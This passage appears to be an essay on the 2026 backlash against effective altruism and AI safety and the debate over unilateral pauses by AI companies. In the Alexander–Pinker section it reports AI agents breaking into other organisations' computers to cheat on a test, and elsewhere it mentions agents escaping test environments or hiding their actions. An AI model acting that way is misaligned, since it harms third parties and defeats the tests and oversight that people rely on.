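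Politicians responded within about two days. Republican Senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell", and Bernie Sanders began drafting a bill to imprison people for 20 years for working on superintelligence. Dario Amodei published his plan for pacing AI development, and the heads of several rival companies backed the idea.

### The administration's answer

President Trump took the other side, telling Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, on 14 September that AI would not be taking over the world and that "The whole thing is a hoax." Scribner (2026), in *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*, reports that a Defense Department account posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism". Emil Michael, an under secretary at the department, told Fox News that the push for AI safety came from a "pretty dystopian" ideology. On 16 September, an account linked to the department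 posted a picture of Trump with a raised fist and said that the United States would "NEVER be an effective altruist country".

*Behind the Trump administration's pro-AI meme campaign* (Gold, 2026) described the posts as part of a wider effort to cast effective altruists as the enemy. A week later, *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO* (Curi and Caputo, 2026) reported that the president's allies were trying to make Amodei the face of "doomerism".

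The quarrel with Anthropic began before Coxon's post. Earlier in 2026, the company refused to let the military use its models for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, which put a $200 million contract at risk. The Dossier's *The Pentagon, Anthropic, and The Battle For AI Control* presented that dispute as effective altruists trying to impose their morality on the government.

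But the administration was divided over AI. In May, David Sacks, a Trump adviser and investor, had persuaded the president to scrap an order that would have subjected AI models to an extended government review. According to Mint's *Inside the White House tussle to sway Trump on AI*, this surprised and displeased the chief of staff, Susie Wiles, and the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, who feared that AI-led cyberattacks could damage the banks. Neither is known as an effective altruist, and Bessent's worry did not depend on theories about the far future.

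Critics on the left joined in for their own reasons. In *What's the Matter With Effective Altruism?*, published in *The Nation*, Futrelle (2026) argued that the movement's excesses went well beyond the AI doomerism Trump had complained about. Over the following weeks, the movement's opponents made five main accusations, some of which contradict each other. For example, the Dossier says that effective altruists overwhelmingly vote Democratic, while a critique in a student newspaper says that nearly all the powerful people on both sides of the AI argument are right of centre.

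### The charge of a sexual cult

The crudest accusation is the title of SE Gyges's *AI Safety Is Mostly A Sex Cult In Berkeley, California* (2026). Gyges, who writes a newsletter about AI, argues that the field's intellectual centre is a circle around Yudkowsky, and that everyone else in AI safety in effect acts as a smokescreen for it. Gyges says members know how odd the centre looks, so they hide their connection to it when they advise politicians.

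Gyges has good evidence of Yudkowsky's influence. Yudkowsky helped DeepMind find funding, and in a 2023 post Sam Altman said that Yudkowsky had done more than anyone else to accelerate AGI and had been "critical in the decision to start openai". Gyges is also right that people play down their ties. Some who are close to the centre of the community call themselves only "rationalist adjacent", and many effective altruists stopped using the name after FTX collapsed. Playing down an ordinary connection makes it look like a secret when a critic finds it.

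The sexual part of the charge has much weaker support. Gyges quotes Roon, a pseudonymous OpenAI employee, who wrote that Yudkowsky's circle were "so deep in their sex cult" that others struggled to take them seriously. Roon gave no evidence, and also called Yudkowsky "a good man" and one of the century's most powerful philosophers. Roon works for a company that Yudkowsky wants to stop, and the insult is not reliable evidence about anyone's private life. Unusual relationships between consenting adults would not make a community a cult either.

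Coercion would be a serious matter, and the accounts of life at Leverage Research and CFAR are troubling. But those accounts concern particular groups in particular years, and don't show that a whole field is a cult, still less a sexual one. Most of the safety papers that Silva and Oduro counted were about technical subjects, and it is very unlikely that their authors are all covering for a social circle in Berkeley.

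### Who pays for the message

Sacks calls the groups that warn about AI a "Doomer Industrial Complex". He says that organisations linked to effective altruism are pushing for regulation that could handicap the United States against other countries. His accusation is more serious than a complaint about lobbying, because if the same few donors pay for research institutes, courses and campaigns, the public may wrongly assume that these groups came to agree independently.

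Coefficient Giving pays for much of the field and also funds a centre for journalists, and the Future of Life Institute pays video-makers. Readers therefore have good reason to ask who funded a report before counting it as an independent opinion. But this funding does not easily explain the views of Hubinger or Marks, whose salaries came from one of the companies they were warning about, or of Hinton, who gave up a job at Google. Sacks's point about competition is also an argument about the cost of regulation, which could be high even if every campaigner were unpaid.

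The movement's supporters answered that its opponents were running a funded campaign of their own. In *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (2026), Tyler Johnston sorted more than 10,000 posts from dozens of accounts on X into nine lines of attack, such as calling effective altruism a "doomer cult" or tying AI safety to the "woke left". All nine predated Coxon's resignation but became much more common immediately after it. Much of the activity came from accounts connected to the White House, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and political groups allied with the AI industry, including Leading the Future. Johnston is himself an advocate who founded the Midas Project, a non-profit that campaigns to hold AI companies to account.

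Johnston's evidence shows that people with an interest in avoiding regulation helped to spread the attacks, but not that anyone coordinated them. A viral post would provoke a burst of replies even if every critic acted alone, and he chose the accounts because they took part in the backlash. A comparison with accounts that warn about AI might have shown a similar burst and similar links to donors. Johnston also names prominent critics with no known industry connections, some of them on the left, and agrees that wealthy safety groups deserve scepticism.

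There is firmer evidence of payment from earlier in the year. The Insider's *Американская НКО оплатила кампанию в соцсетях в поддержку ИИ*, a Russian summary of a WIRED investigation, reports that Build American AI, a group linked to Leading the Future, paid for a social media campaign praising American technology. In the next stage, marketing agencies offered creators $5,000 for a TikTok video about the threat from China. In the suggested script, the creator claimed to have just learned how hard China was trying to win.

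Leading the Future says leaders of OpenAI and other technology companies support it. OpenAI said it had not, as a company, given money to either group. OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman later backed out of a second $25 million donation to Leading the Future, according to news coverage collected in Shapira's *Trump and the AI Safety Vibe Shift, With Robert Wright*. The influencer campaign began months before Coxon resigned, so it does not prove that anyone paid for September's posts. Both sides have paid messengers, so funding alone is no reason to believe one over the other.

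### Regulation that suits the companies

Another accusation is that warnings about extinction help the largest companies obtain rules that protect them from competition. In *P(doom)*, an article in Imperial College London's student newspaper, Mathur (2026) suggests that people close to effective altruism would probably get a seat on any new regulator. Critics quoted in the article warn that the rules could shut small developers and freely downloadable models out of data centres, leaving a few companies too big for governments to let fail. Jaan Tallinn told audiences around the UN General Assembly that he was "completely terrified". He could make billions of dollars from his stake in Anthropic, but Mathur was inclined to believe that he was sincere.

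The economic reasoning is sound, because large companies can afford lawyers and elaborate tests and small ones often cannot. A reader of one critic's blog doubted that this matters much, because the capital needed already keeps nearly everyone out. Another replied that start-ups can buy computing power like any other commodity but need specialists to comply with rules. Anthropic also had a lot at stake that autumn, since it was preparing to go public at a valuation approaching $2 trillion.

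But the companies have not acted as if regulation would help them. OpenAI lobbied to weaken the EU's AI Act, and its co-founder gave millions to a political group that opposes strict rules. The accusation fits Anthropic better, because it has asked for regulation and rules modelled on its existing practices would cost it less than they would cost its rivals. It fits Coxon badly, because he wanted limits that his former employer would also have to obey, and a halt to capability improvements would be expensive for a company whose value depends on better models.

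The text of a rule, including whether it exempts small developers and who carries out the tests, matters more in judging the accusation than its supporters' friends and investments, which can't prove or disprove it. Even a rule that favours large companies might address a real danger. Large drug companies can pay for clinical trials more easily than small ones, but untested drugs can kill people.

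Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* makes a broader complaint about the industry's power, arguing that technology companies have taught the public to treat their employees as the only people who understand AI, so that both enthusiasm and terror advertise the product. The linguist Emily Bender similarly objected to how the news coverage decided who counted as an expert. This is a fair criticism of interviewers who were too stunned to ask Hinton or Hubinger for their reasons. Coxon was most credible about what his colleagues believed, which he had seen for himself. People outside the companies can also study whether those beliefs are correct.

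### Whether odd people can be right

Josh Marshall, the founder of the political site Talking Points Memo, noted that Coxon had spent his formative years among London's rationalists. Marshall described effective altruism, rationalism and longtermism, at least in their popular forms, as a mixture of absurd and nonsensical ideas, and said it gave him "a lot of pause" that so many people who fear AI come from that world. But he added that the absurdity of the ideas would not make AI safe. In a later post on the site, he observed that the same kinds of people were everywhere in both the industry and the safety movement, so any reason to distrust them is also a reason to distrust those building AI.

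The Dossier's *What Is Effective Altruism* lists some of the ideas that critics have in mind. In 2015 William MacAskill and Amanda Askell, a philosopher now at Anthropic, argued that killing wild predators might reduce suffering. Others in the movement worry about shrimp or insects. *The critics of the effective altruism movement don't understand it* (Singer, 2026) reports that a memo circulating in the White House accused effective altruists of "putting shrimp over families". Peter Singer, the philosopher whose work inspired much of the movement, replied that one of the movement's evaluators has directed $1.4 billion to the charities it recommends, which should save more than 340,000 lives. That is about $4,100 per life. Singer's reply shows that the movement also helps families, but it has no bearing on AI.

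A list of strange opinions can still be evidence, because if a method of reasoning often leads to conclusions that almost everyone rejects, people should be more careful about accepting its next one. The writer Venkatesh Rao, who has known rationalists for nearly 20 years, develops this argument without personal abuse in *EA Safety* (2026). He says his friends in the movement have at least as much integrity as he does. He objects to moral reasoning that is abstract and light on evidence when it is combined with a strong urge to act on the result. In his view, people who reason this way express doubt with numbers, such as 60 per cent instead of 80, but seldom doubt the assumptions that produced the numbers.

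A probability estimate can account for part of this criticism. Suppose a person's model of AI implies a 20 per cent risk of extinction, but they think there is only a 50 per cent chance that the model is any good. If they would otherwise put the risk at 2 per cent, their overall estimate should be 11 per cent, which is lower but still alarming. More fundamentally, Rao argues that some disagreements cannot be expressed this way, because people from another moral tradition or a practical trade may notice things that the model leaves out. He wants checks on the movement as its power grows. That is a good argument for including other kinds of people in decisions about AI, and it would apply equally to the executives who now make those decisions.

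Surveys of researchers can partly test whether concern about AI depends on the movement's peculiar reasoning. In a 2022 survey by AI Impacts, a research group with roots in the rationalist community, the typical machine-learning researcher put the risk of extinction or something similarly bad at 5 per cent, or 10 per cent when the question specified losing control of AI. In a later survey that Noahpinion cites, the average was between 15 and 20 per cent, because a minority gave much higher figures. Researchers can be wrong about the future of their field, but their answers make it hard to argue that only people with the movement's more unusual views are worried.

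### Salvation and doom

The Dossier also calls effective altruism a "secular cult" with a "priesthood" that chooses which causes deserve money. Cal Newport, a computer scientist who writes about technology and work, directs the religious comparison mainly at the companies. The day after Coxon resigned, he guessed in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay* that their leaders had absorbed a "technological salvation ideology", a phrase he took from the writer Adam Becker. He wrote that they hope to summon a digital deity that will either heal or destroy the world, and that they see themselves as prophets of a new Messianic age.

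The comparison could explain why people would build a machine they think might kill them, since someone who expects paradise may accept a terrible risk to reach it. But Newport offered this as a guess about motives, and Marks gave a simpler explanation in his public response to Coxon, saying that companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors. Neither motive requires a belief in salvation, although some founders may also hold that belief.

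Newport's argument is also more practical than its language suggests. He does not believe that language-model agents can become superintelligent on their own, but he worries about those that have hacking tools, few safeguards and permission to run for days without supervision. He compares them to horses with Gatling guns loose in Times Square. He thinks Anthropic and OpenAI could stop developing such agents and lose almost no revenue, and he suggested that Congress might act after a boycott.

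His confidence about the limits of these systems looked doubtful even then, since OpenAI had announced a mathematical breakthrough by one of its models the day before. The claim about revenue is doubtful too, because the ability to work unsupervised for long periods also makes an agent useful for doing an employee's work. But Newport shows that a person can reject the prophecy and still want governments to restrain the companies. Researchers can check whether an agent escapes its test environment or hides what it is doing, whereas religious predictions of the end of the world usually rest on faith.

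### Alexander and Pinker

The community's best-known reply to its critics began as a personal quarrel. On 20 September Scott Alexander challenged Steven Pinker, a Harvard psychologist and longtime critic, to a public debate about AI. In a passage reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023), Pinker accused people worried about AI of a "bad epistemic habit" of building long chains of reasoning out of doubtful assumptions. Such chains are fragile, because five independent assumptions that are each 80 per cent likely have only a 33 per cent chance of all being true. But a 33 per cent chance of extinction would still be an emergency, and it matches the top of the range Alexander has given.

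Alexander was angrier about what he saw as personal attacks. He accused Pinker of saying, or helping others say, that people worried about AI were paranoid, that they feared it only because they were men, and that their "unconventional lifestyles" made them untrustworthy.

Pinker (2026), in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, declined the debate because such events reward clever insults and appeal to the psychology of dominance. He praised Alexander's integrity and denied ever calling him names. He stood by calling most doom scenarios preposterous, but said that attacking an idea is different from attacking a person. That distinction is sound and justifies his use of "preposterous", but it would not justify sharing a post about anyone's lifestyle, if he did share one.

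Pinker mainly argued that intelligence is not a single quantity that can grow without limit, and that people who fear AI confuse intelligence with a desire to dominate. According to IT之家's *哈佛大学心理学家：渲染“AI 末日”无助于应对风险，应审慎开展安全工程*, a Chinese summary of the letter, he also conceded that he had underestimated how capable language models would become and had not expected companies to release them so recklessly.

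Alexander answered with an open letter of his own. He agreed that debates are a bad way to find the truth, and admitted that he had wanted one because he thought Pinker's public writing "dishonorable" and would have enjoyed watching him squirm. That motive was at odds with the calm reasoning that rationalists recommend. Andrew Critch had warned that year about the harm such hostility can do.

Alexander's reply on intelligence was much better. He wrote that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in the ordinary sense of the word, and that nobody has given a good reason why progress should stop just short of human ability. He quoted predictions from 2019 onwards in which Pinker doubted that the models would improve much. An OpenAI model had since solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion. Alexander also cited research in which a single factor explained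 about 80 per cent of the variation in AI models' scores on very different tests. He mocked the idea that intelligence has too many dimensions to compare by describing a 2017 joke paper which "proves" that no machine can ever be larger than a human, because size has many dimensions too.

This answers Pinker's doubts about whether AI will keep improving, but it does not establish what a very capable AI would try to do, which is the subject of his argument about dominance. The Hugging Face attack is more relevant to that argument. The agents broke into other organisations' computers to cheat on a test, with no evident wish to rule anyone. An AI can therefore cause serious harm without a desire for power, as people worried about AI have long argued. The incident cannot show how much worse such behaviour might become.

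Pinker (2026) replied at length on 23 November in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* He opened with a passage from "AI 2027", a forecast that Alexander co-wrote, in which an AI kills nearly everyone with biological weapons. He remarked that 2027, the forecast's most likely year, was only about six weeks away. This was misleading, because 2027 was the most likely year for the arrival of extremely capable AI, and the passage he quoted puts the killing in mid-2030.

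The two men disagree less about what to do than their letters suggest. Pinker takes bioterrorism, cyberattacks and poorly constrained AI agents seriously, and wants independent oversight, legal accountability and human control. Alexander wants better safety research and an international agreement to slow AI down.

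## The debate over whether safety-minded companies should stop alone

At the end of October 2026, while still arguing with Pinker, Scott Alexander began another argument, this time with people who share his fear of AI. His post *Against SURA* attacks the view that companies, employees and countries that take the danger seriously must stop building advanced AI now, whatever their rivals do. Alexander would like the whole world to pause, but he thinks extinction becomes more likely if only the careful people stop.

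### Offers to slow down together

Some heads of AI companies had already said that they would slow down if everyone did. Shapira's *Special Report* replays a January interview with Demis Hassabis, then the head of Google DeepMind. The interviewer asked whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every other company and country would join. "I think so," Hassabis answered, adding that the coordination would be hard. In July, one of DeepMind's policy leads responded to talk of a coordinated slowdown with a cartoon of someone pointing a rifle at a person in a PauseAI hat. Shapira wondered whether Hassabis had been speaking for the company.

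On 28 July more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support international work on the tools needed "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (quoted in Free Beacon's *The Perils of Pausing AI*). Automated development means using AI to build more advanced AI. The signatories wanted the means to slow down, a smaller request than a slowdown.

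Dario Amodei went further in September, after OpenAI's agents had hacked Hugging Face and Coxon had resigned. According to The Tribune's *Is Amodei’s call for an AI pause self-serving*, he called for slower development until companies could credibly control their models. He wanted independent evaluators inside the companies and a new organisation to set common safety standards. He also wanted democracies to cooperate on the slowdown and include China. The Tribune suspected that the companies would run the new organisation themselves, and asked whether American competition law would let rivals agree to hold back. Competition law could be a serious obstacle unless governments authorise the agreement, because it exists largely to stop competitors from restricting output together.

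Amodei's November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, turned to legislation, proposing mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the companies and government power to block risky training. Companies would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He opposed a general pause. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, notes that Amodei presented his proposals as a minimum. Anthropic took some steps towards them without waiting for a law, and OpenAI agreed to allow some form of embedded evaluator, as Mowshowitz reports in *AI #197*.

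The same essay defends Anthropic's "race to the top", in which one company shows that a responsible practice is possible and its rivals copy it. Amodei asks recruits who choose Anthropic because of such a practice to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies soon become much more interested in the practice. Mowshowitz likes the idea but says a company can set an example from second place. If he is right, Anthropic could give up its lead and keep much of this influence, though it would still have to be good enough to attract talented engineers.

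Anthropic had also weakened its promise to hold back even if competitors did not. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, explains that under the new version, published earlier in 2026, the company could release a potentially unsafe model if a competitor had done so first. Anthropic said that keeping the old rule while others pressed ahead would not make the world safer. Karnofsky, who joined after the company made the original promises, argued for the change. Mowshowitz was glad that Anthropic had announced the change in advance, but thought it would make companies and governments less willing to trust each other's commitments, and a coordinated slowdown depends on that trust.

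### Alexander's case against SURA

SURA stands for "stop unilaterally, raise awareness". Alexander invented the name for a set of ideas he thought were spreading through the AI risk community. He calls companies, people and governments that take alignment seriously "alignment-pilled", and Mowshowitz, who replied on 2 November, quotes his account of what SURA asks of each:

- Companies must stop, even if they expect the race to continue without them.
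- Employees should quit, whether they work on alignment or on making models more capable, and even if they think their employer is better than its competitors.
- Countries should ban or heavily restrict AI progress, even if they expect others, such as China, to keep going.

Alexander compares two plans, condensed from a longer list in *AI 2040*. Plan A is a global pause, and Plan C covers what to do without one. Vitalik Buterin, a programmer who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, describes Plan C in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026). In his account, safety-minded companies race to widen their lead over the others. When AI is about to become dangerously superintelligent, they agree among themselves to pause and put all their effort into making one system safe. They release it just before less careful rivals catch up. Some contributors to the 2023 forum debate had proposed a similar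 pause near the point of danger.

Alexander prefers Plan A, a global pause, and thinks people should work for it, but he expects it to fail. Most of humanity's chance of survival may therefore depend on Plan C. A global pause needs public concern, informed politicians and ways to detect cheating, while Plan C needs frontier companies whose leaders and staff care about alignment. If those companies close and those employees leave, and no global pause follows, the race continues among the people who worry least. Alexander thinks SURA would even make a global pause less likely. He wants the community to keep to what he considers its traditional strategy of campaigning for Plan A and preparing for Plan C.

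Earlier in the year Alexander had been annoyed by people who confused a unilateral pause with a negotiated one. In March his blog, Astral Codex Ten, published *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, an invented dialogue in which a supporter proposes a monitored agreement with China and an opponent keeps objecting that America would be mad to pause alone. The supporter replies that pause advocates don't think a unilateral pause would work either. By October Alexander believed that many advocates did want a unilateral pause.

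### Whether Plan C could work

Alexander told Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, that a really good version of Plan C would have at least a 90 per cent chance of working. Habryka found it "extremely wild" to expect anyone to solve alignment with a lead of six to twelve months. Alexander explained that he puts the overall risk of doom at 25 per cent. He guessed that a really good Plan C would cut that risk by slightly more than half, because it would be much better than what he expects to happen. His explanation makes the two estimates consistent, but it is not evidence about how much alignment research anyone can finish in a year.

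CA23 (2026), in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, argues that Anthropic is in practice following something like Plan C and will probably have a lead of less than a month to spend on alignment before others catch up. CA23 also gives reasons to support the strategy: it is one of very few fully worked-out plans, Anthropic's commercial success gives it influence over policy, and the company has probably improved some competitors' safety practices.

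In *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, Mowshowitz reports the alignment researcher's worry that a company could lose its lead through theft. Christiano thinks that if a company built a very powerful model and delayed its release to make it safe, there is a good chance that the model, or the methods for building it, would leak or be stolen. He sees a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year if nobody slows down, and a 50 per cent chance of disaster if companies press ahead as fast as they can. He wants them to pause progress on training methods until their security and alignment work are ready.

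Mowshowitz broadly agrees with Alexander about how Plan C would succeed. Researchers would combine partial fixes until AI systems could take over alignment research, and the systems' good behaviour might then reinforce itself. But he sees several ways to reach a p(doom) above 90 per cent. The approach may not work at all, or the companies may carry it out badly, which he expects from their present conduct. Even AI that does what people want could cause disaster if nobody has a sensible idea of what to ask for. He also disputes Alexander's suggestion that models inherit virtue by learning to imitate people. Mowshowitz has a point, since human writing contains plenty of bad conduct, but learning from people might still give a model a better start than learning without them.

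### When stopping alone improves the odds

The dispute is partly about how much SURA would help a global pause and how much it would damage Plan C. Let *a* be the chance of a global pause, and let S_A and S_C be the chances that humanity survives under Plan A and Plan C. Overall survival is then *a* × S_A + (1 − *a*) × S_C. Suppose that SURA raises the chance of a pause by *g* and lowers survival under Plan C by *d*. It improves the overall odds if

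*g* × (S_A − S_C) > *d* × (1 − *a* − *g*).

The left side is the benefit of turning some failed attempts at a pause into successes. The right side is the extra risk if the pause still doesn't happen.

In an invented example, there is a 10 per cent chance of a global pause and a 90 per cent chance of surviving under one, and SURA raises the chance of a pause by 5 percentage points. The table gives the largest loss Plan C could suffer before SURA did more harm than good.

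| Survival under Plan C | Basis for the figure | Largest acceptable loss |
|---|---|---|
| 73 per cent | Alexander's overall risk of 25 per cent, if it includes the invented chance of a pause | 1.0 points |
| 60 per cent | Invented | 1.8 points |
| 50 per cent | Christiano's estimate for pressing ahead as fast as possible | 2.4 points |
| 10 per cent | Invented, for a pessimist | 4.7 points |

Someone who puts survival under Plan C at 60 per cent should reject SURA if it would remove more than about 3 per cent of that chance. Someone pessimistic about Plan C should accept SURA even if it would remove nearly half of their estimated chance, because that chance is already small. This difference in estimates explains much of the disagreement between people who all want a global pause. Habryka thinks Plan C is close to hopeless, while Alexander thinks it could work well.

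They also disagree about whether *g* and *d* are positive. Alexander thinks SURA makes a global pause less likely, in which case it can help only if it improves Plan C. He might be right, partly because Anthropic would probably have less influence over policy if it left the race. But if a company worth nearly $2 trillion stopped developing better products, it would be hard to accuse it of exaggerating the danger to sell them. Mowshowitz thinks extreme forms of SURA could damage Plan C, but guesses that reasonable ones would help it slightly.

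He also distinguishes between everyone following SURA and one person doing so. With the same invented figures, a small step that lowers the chance of survival under Plan C by one point must raise the chance of a pause by about three points to be worthwhile if survival under Plan C is 60 per cent, but by only slightly more than one if it is 10 per cent. Coxon's resignation is a favourable case. He had been making models more capable, so Plan C did not lose an alignment researcher, and an enormous audience heard his warning. An excellent but unknown alignment researcher would harm Plan C more by leaving and would attract less attention.

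The formula leaves out several moral objections. Some people think it is wrong to help build something that might kill everyone, even if refusing would slightly raise the risk. Most people whose lives are at stake have not agreed to the risk. The formula also treats all futures where humanity survives as equally good, including one where a company or an AI rules everyone else.

### Irving's pause with a way back

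A company can pause temporarily instead of racing or stopping for good. Geoffrey Irving, a safety researcher who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, accused Alexander of attacking a straw man and said that Alexander admits as much deep in his post. *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026) describes a better version of a unilateral pause. A leading company announces that it has stopped its frontier training runs, and perhaps its smaller capabilities experiments too. It moves the staff to alignment and products instead of dismissing them, and resumes training if other companies do not pause in response.

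A company that pauses alone can define the pause to suit its own teams and projects, which is much easier than agreeing on a definition with every rival. It would then offer to adapt the definition as others joined. Game theorists have studied similar strategies in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where a player can begin by cooperating and stop if the other player doesn't reciprocate. Cooperating first means giving something up, but the loss is limited.

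Irving also disputes the idea that a company would be more willing to promise to pause if its rivals did than to pause alone. To keep such a promise, the company would have to judge from ambiguous evidence whether its rivals had stopped, and think through how they would respond. He doubts that companies often act on such evidence. His own plan partly shares this problem, because a company that had paused would need similar evidence to decide whether to resume training. If a rival announced a pause but kept training in secret, the company could wait too long to resume.

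A comparison with invented numbers shows why it matters whether a company can reverse its stop. Suppose a permanent stop adds 5 points to the chance of a global pause and takes 5 points off the chance of survival under Plan C. If that chance was 60 per cent, the stop lowers humanity's overall chance of survival by about 2.8 points. Irving's version might add only 3 points to the chance of a pause, because it demands less of the company, but take only half a point off survival under Plan C. It would raise the overall chance of survival by about half a point.

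How much a company would lose by pausing also depends on how far ahead it is. If CA23 is right that Anthropic's lead will be less than a month, a pause of a few weeks could use up all of it. But a lead that short would allow very little alignment work under Plan C, so Anthropic would be giving up less than Alexander supposes. It could still lose customers, recruits and political influence if it fell behind, and those might be harder to recover.

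Irving's complaint about the straw man is partly fair. Alexander's definition of SURA includes having "no plan for what happens if race dynamics continue anyway", so Irving's proposal is not SURA. But some people hold the strict view. Elmore, for instance, has told employees of the leading companies to quit. Alexander's arguments against her position may be good, but they do not rule out every pause that begins with one company.

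### How likely a global pause is

Alexander's expectation that a global pause will fail is easy to defend on the record so far. Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse* reports that the American and Chinese governments have refused to slow AI through regulation. Free Beacon argues that a treaty would not work anyway. Five countries had recognised nuclear arsenals when the nuclear non-proliferation treaty took effect, and four more have since built the bomb. Free Beacon credits American protection, more than the treaty, with persuading allies not to build their own.

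Four new nuclear powers in more than half a century is arguably a good result, and better than many people feared. However, a ban on superintelligence might have to be much stricter. The world has survived nine nuclear powers, but if Yudkowsky is right, it would not survive one country building a superintelligence it could not control.

In October more than two dozen researchers proposed a way to make cheating harder. Two of them, William Fithian and Wesley Holliday, explained it to Nautilus. Factories would stop making chips that can train new frontier models and instead make chips that can only run existing ones. The pause would last perhaps ten years, and people could keep using the AI they already had. Because only a few firms dominate the supply of advanced chips, governments would have fewer places to watch. The plan requires governments to act but doesn't require any careful company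 to stop first, so Alexander could support it without accepting SURA.

The third part of SURA, a country stopping alone, received less attention than the first two. Habryka thought a government should be willing to risk war if a foreign company was working towards superintelligence. Alexander answered that the problem would arise only in the unlikely case that the American government was very worried and the Chinese government was not. If both governments were worried, they could negotiate, and if the American government was not worried, it would not stop. For the same reason, Alexander's own objection to a country pausing alone would seldom apply.

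Others in the community worry that a pause might last too long. In 2023, Belrose feared that the institutions enforcing one might become permanent. Katja Grace, the founder of AI Impacts, considers such fears badly out of proportion. In *Live disagreements with people around me* (2026), she argues that stopping dangerous AI soon matters far more than avoiding too much regulation. She compares people who fear a permanent stop to someone on fire who refuses to be put out in case they can never get warm again. She thinks people are unlikely to forget about AI if it is as valuable as its supporters say.

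The comparison works better for society than for one company, because society could resume AI development after a pause with its knowledge intact, while a company that stopped alone might lose its customers and staff to rivals. Grace also thinks it is not very dangerous to involve the public, which some of her acquaintances treat as "a kind of wild and crazy god". Alexander wants to raise public awareness too, because Plan A depends on it, but he objects to asking careful companies and their staff to raise it by leaving.

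### The moral argument

Mowshowitz begins his reply with the ordinary intuition that people helping to build something that might kill everyone should stop unless they have a very good reason not to. He calls racing to superintelligence "deontologically evil", meaning wrong as a kind of act and not only because of its results. He does not usually judge actions this way, and he accepts that the benefits might at some point justify racing, but he wants anyone who chooses to race to admit what they are doing.

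Alexander compared working on frontier AI with using it. The comparison appalled Mowshowitz, because one person's use of a model has a tiny economic effect, while an employee works directly on the dangerous system. Mowshowitz also rejected the excuse that somebody else would do the work anyway. Alexander's case depends partly on that claim, but he offers it as more than an excuse, since a reckless replacement could endanger other people.

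Buterin, who had considered Alexander one of his top five heroes since his teens, disagreed with him. He had learned from Alexander's essays of the 2010s to prefer "asymmetric weapons", methods that work better for people who are right than for people who are wrong. Careful argument qualifies because it is easier to make a good case for something true, whereas violence works equally well for either side. In Buterin's view, Plan C fails this test because any group can tell itself that AI is dangerous, that its own members are the good guys, and that they must therefore build it first.

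Buterin compares Plan C with a nationalistic post by an American technology entrepreneur. He finds Alexander's tone much wiser but thinks the two plans amount to the same thing in practice. He blames a shift among the Bay Area's AI thinkers from a "large-coalition" to a "small-coalition" outlook. Roughly, the first means looking for rules that many different groups could accept, and the second means asking how a group they trust can win. He also has some sympathy for Chinese companies that publish their models' weights, which would let people outside a few American firms use advanced AI. Buterin says he has only medium confidence in all this.

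His comparison is most convincing on who decides. Under Plan C, a handful of companies would choose when to pause, what counts as safe and when to release a system that could transform everyone's life. But the plan also includes a pause among rivals, which is a kind of bargain, and Alexander, unlike a nationalist who wants to win the race, would abandon the plan for a global agreement.

Alexander answered Buterin on X. He agreed that bargains are best and repeated that he wants a mutual pause or, failing that, a pause among the careful companies, though he accepted that they might not manage one. He wrote that he had never suggested pressing the better side to "unilaterally surrender" when bargaining fails. Ben Pace, who works with Habryka on LessWrong, quotes four of Alexander's comparisons in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (2026). Alexander thinks both American parties lie constantly,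 but he would not ask good people to stop voting for the Democrats. Nor would he ask Ukraine's soldiers to desert because war is evil, or one country to give up its nuclear weapons while its enemies keep theirs. He hates Twitter but stays there because he doesn't want to leave it to bad people.

In most of these examples, the better side's actions do not threaten the people it is trying to protect. Voting for a Democrat does not directly risk human extinction, but a careful company that builds superintelligence might cause the disaster itself. Nuclear weapons are the closest comparison, but a country can own them for decades without using them, while superintelligence might be dangerous as soon as a company builds it.

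Pace therefore offers other comparisons. In one, drug cartels are arming themselves to overthrow the Mexican government, and a group of citizens arms itself to overthrow the government first, promising to restore democracy afterwards. Pace asks whether the government should reward the citizens or arrest them too. In another, the reader runs a country that already has all the nuclear weapons it could want. A second country is secretly building enough of them to seize power by threatening human extinction. A third races to make the same threat first, planning to take power and then disempower the second.

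Both of these examples put the reader in charge of a government that can stop everyone, and Alexander already agrees that governments should do so if they can. He and his critics disagree about what to do when nobody can stop everyone. Pace's last example, about an employee of an AI safety company, fits that situation better. The company starts building a doomsday device because its staff are more upstanding than a competitor's and slightly smarter about safety. Most readers would probably want the employee to quit. Alexander could reply that the answer is less obvious if the employee might make the device harmless and nobody can stop the competitor.

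### The charge of "handoverism"

Plan C is meant to end with an AI that does what people want, but somebody must still decide what it should do. In late 2026 people began using the word "handoverism" for the idea that humans should hand that decision to the AI. Mowshowitz, in *Being Against Handoverism*, quotes an Axios report that executives at leading AI companies were attacking the idea that humanity should surrender some decision-making power to superintelligent systems, which sources described as a common view inside Anthropic. Critics told Axios that this could lead people to forfeit their free will.

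Amodei denied believing in handoverism, which the policy writer Dean Ball had called "the silent consensus". He wrote that AI must answer to legitimate democratic processes, and that the case against autocracy applies equally to government by AI. He distinguished government by AI from letting AI carry out a whole task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug, which he thinks is often useful. He also said Anthropic did not expect it to be safe for Claude to build its own successors without meaningful human supervision. Jan Leike of Anthropic also disavowed handoverism.

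Mowshowitz often criticises Anthropic, but he defended Amodei over the alleged plan to put AI in charge. He found that Amodei's denial matched his other public statements. The closest thing to contrary evidence was a slide from a 2023 presentation about the company's scaling policy, and Amodei was not the speaker. Mowshowitz thought the accusation came largely from OpenAI, a competitor with an interest in making Anthropic look sinister. Anonymous sources and one old slide are weak evidence of such a plan.

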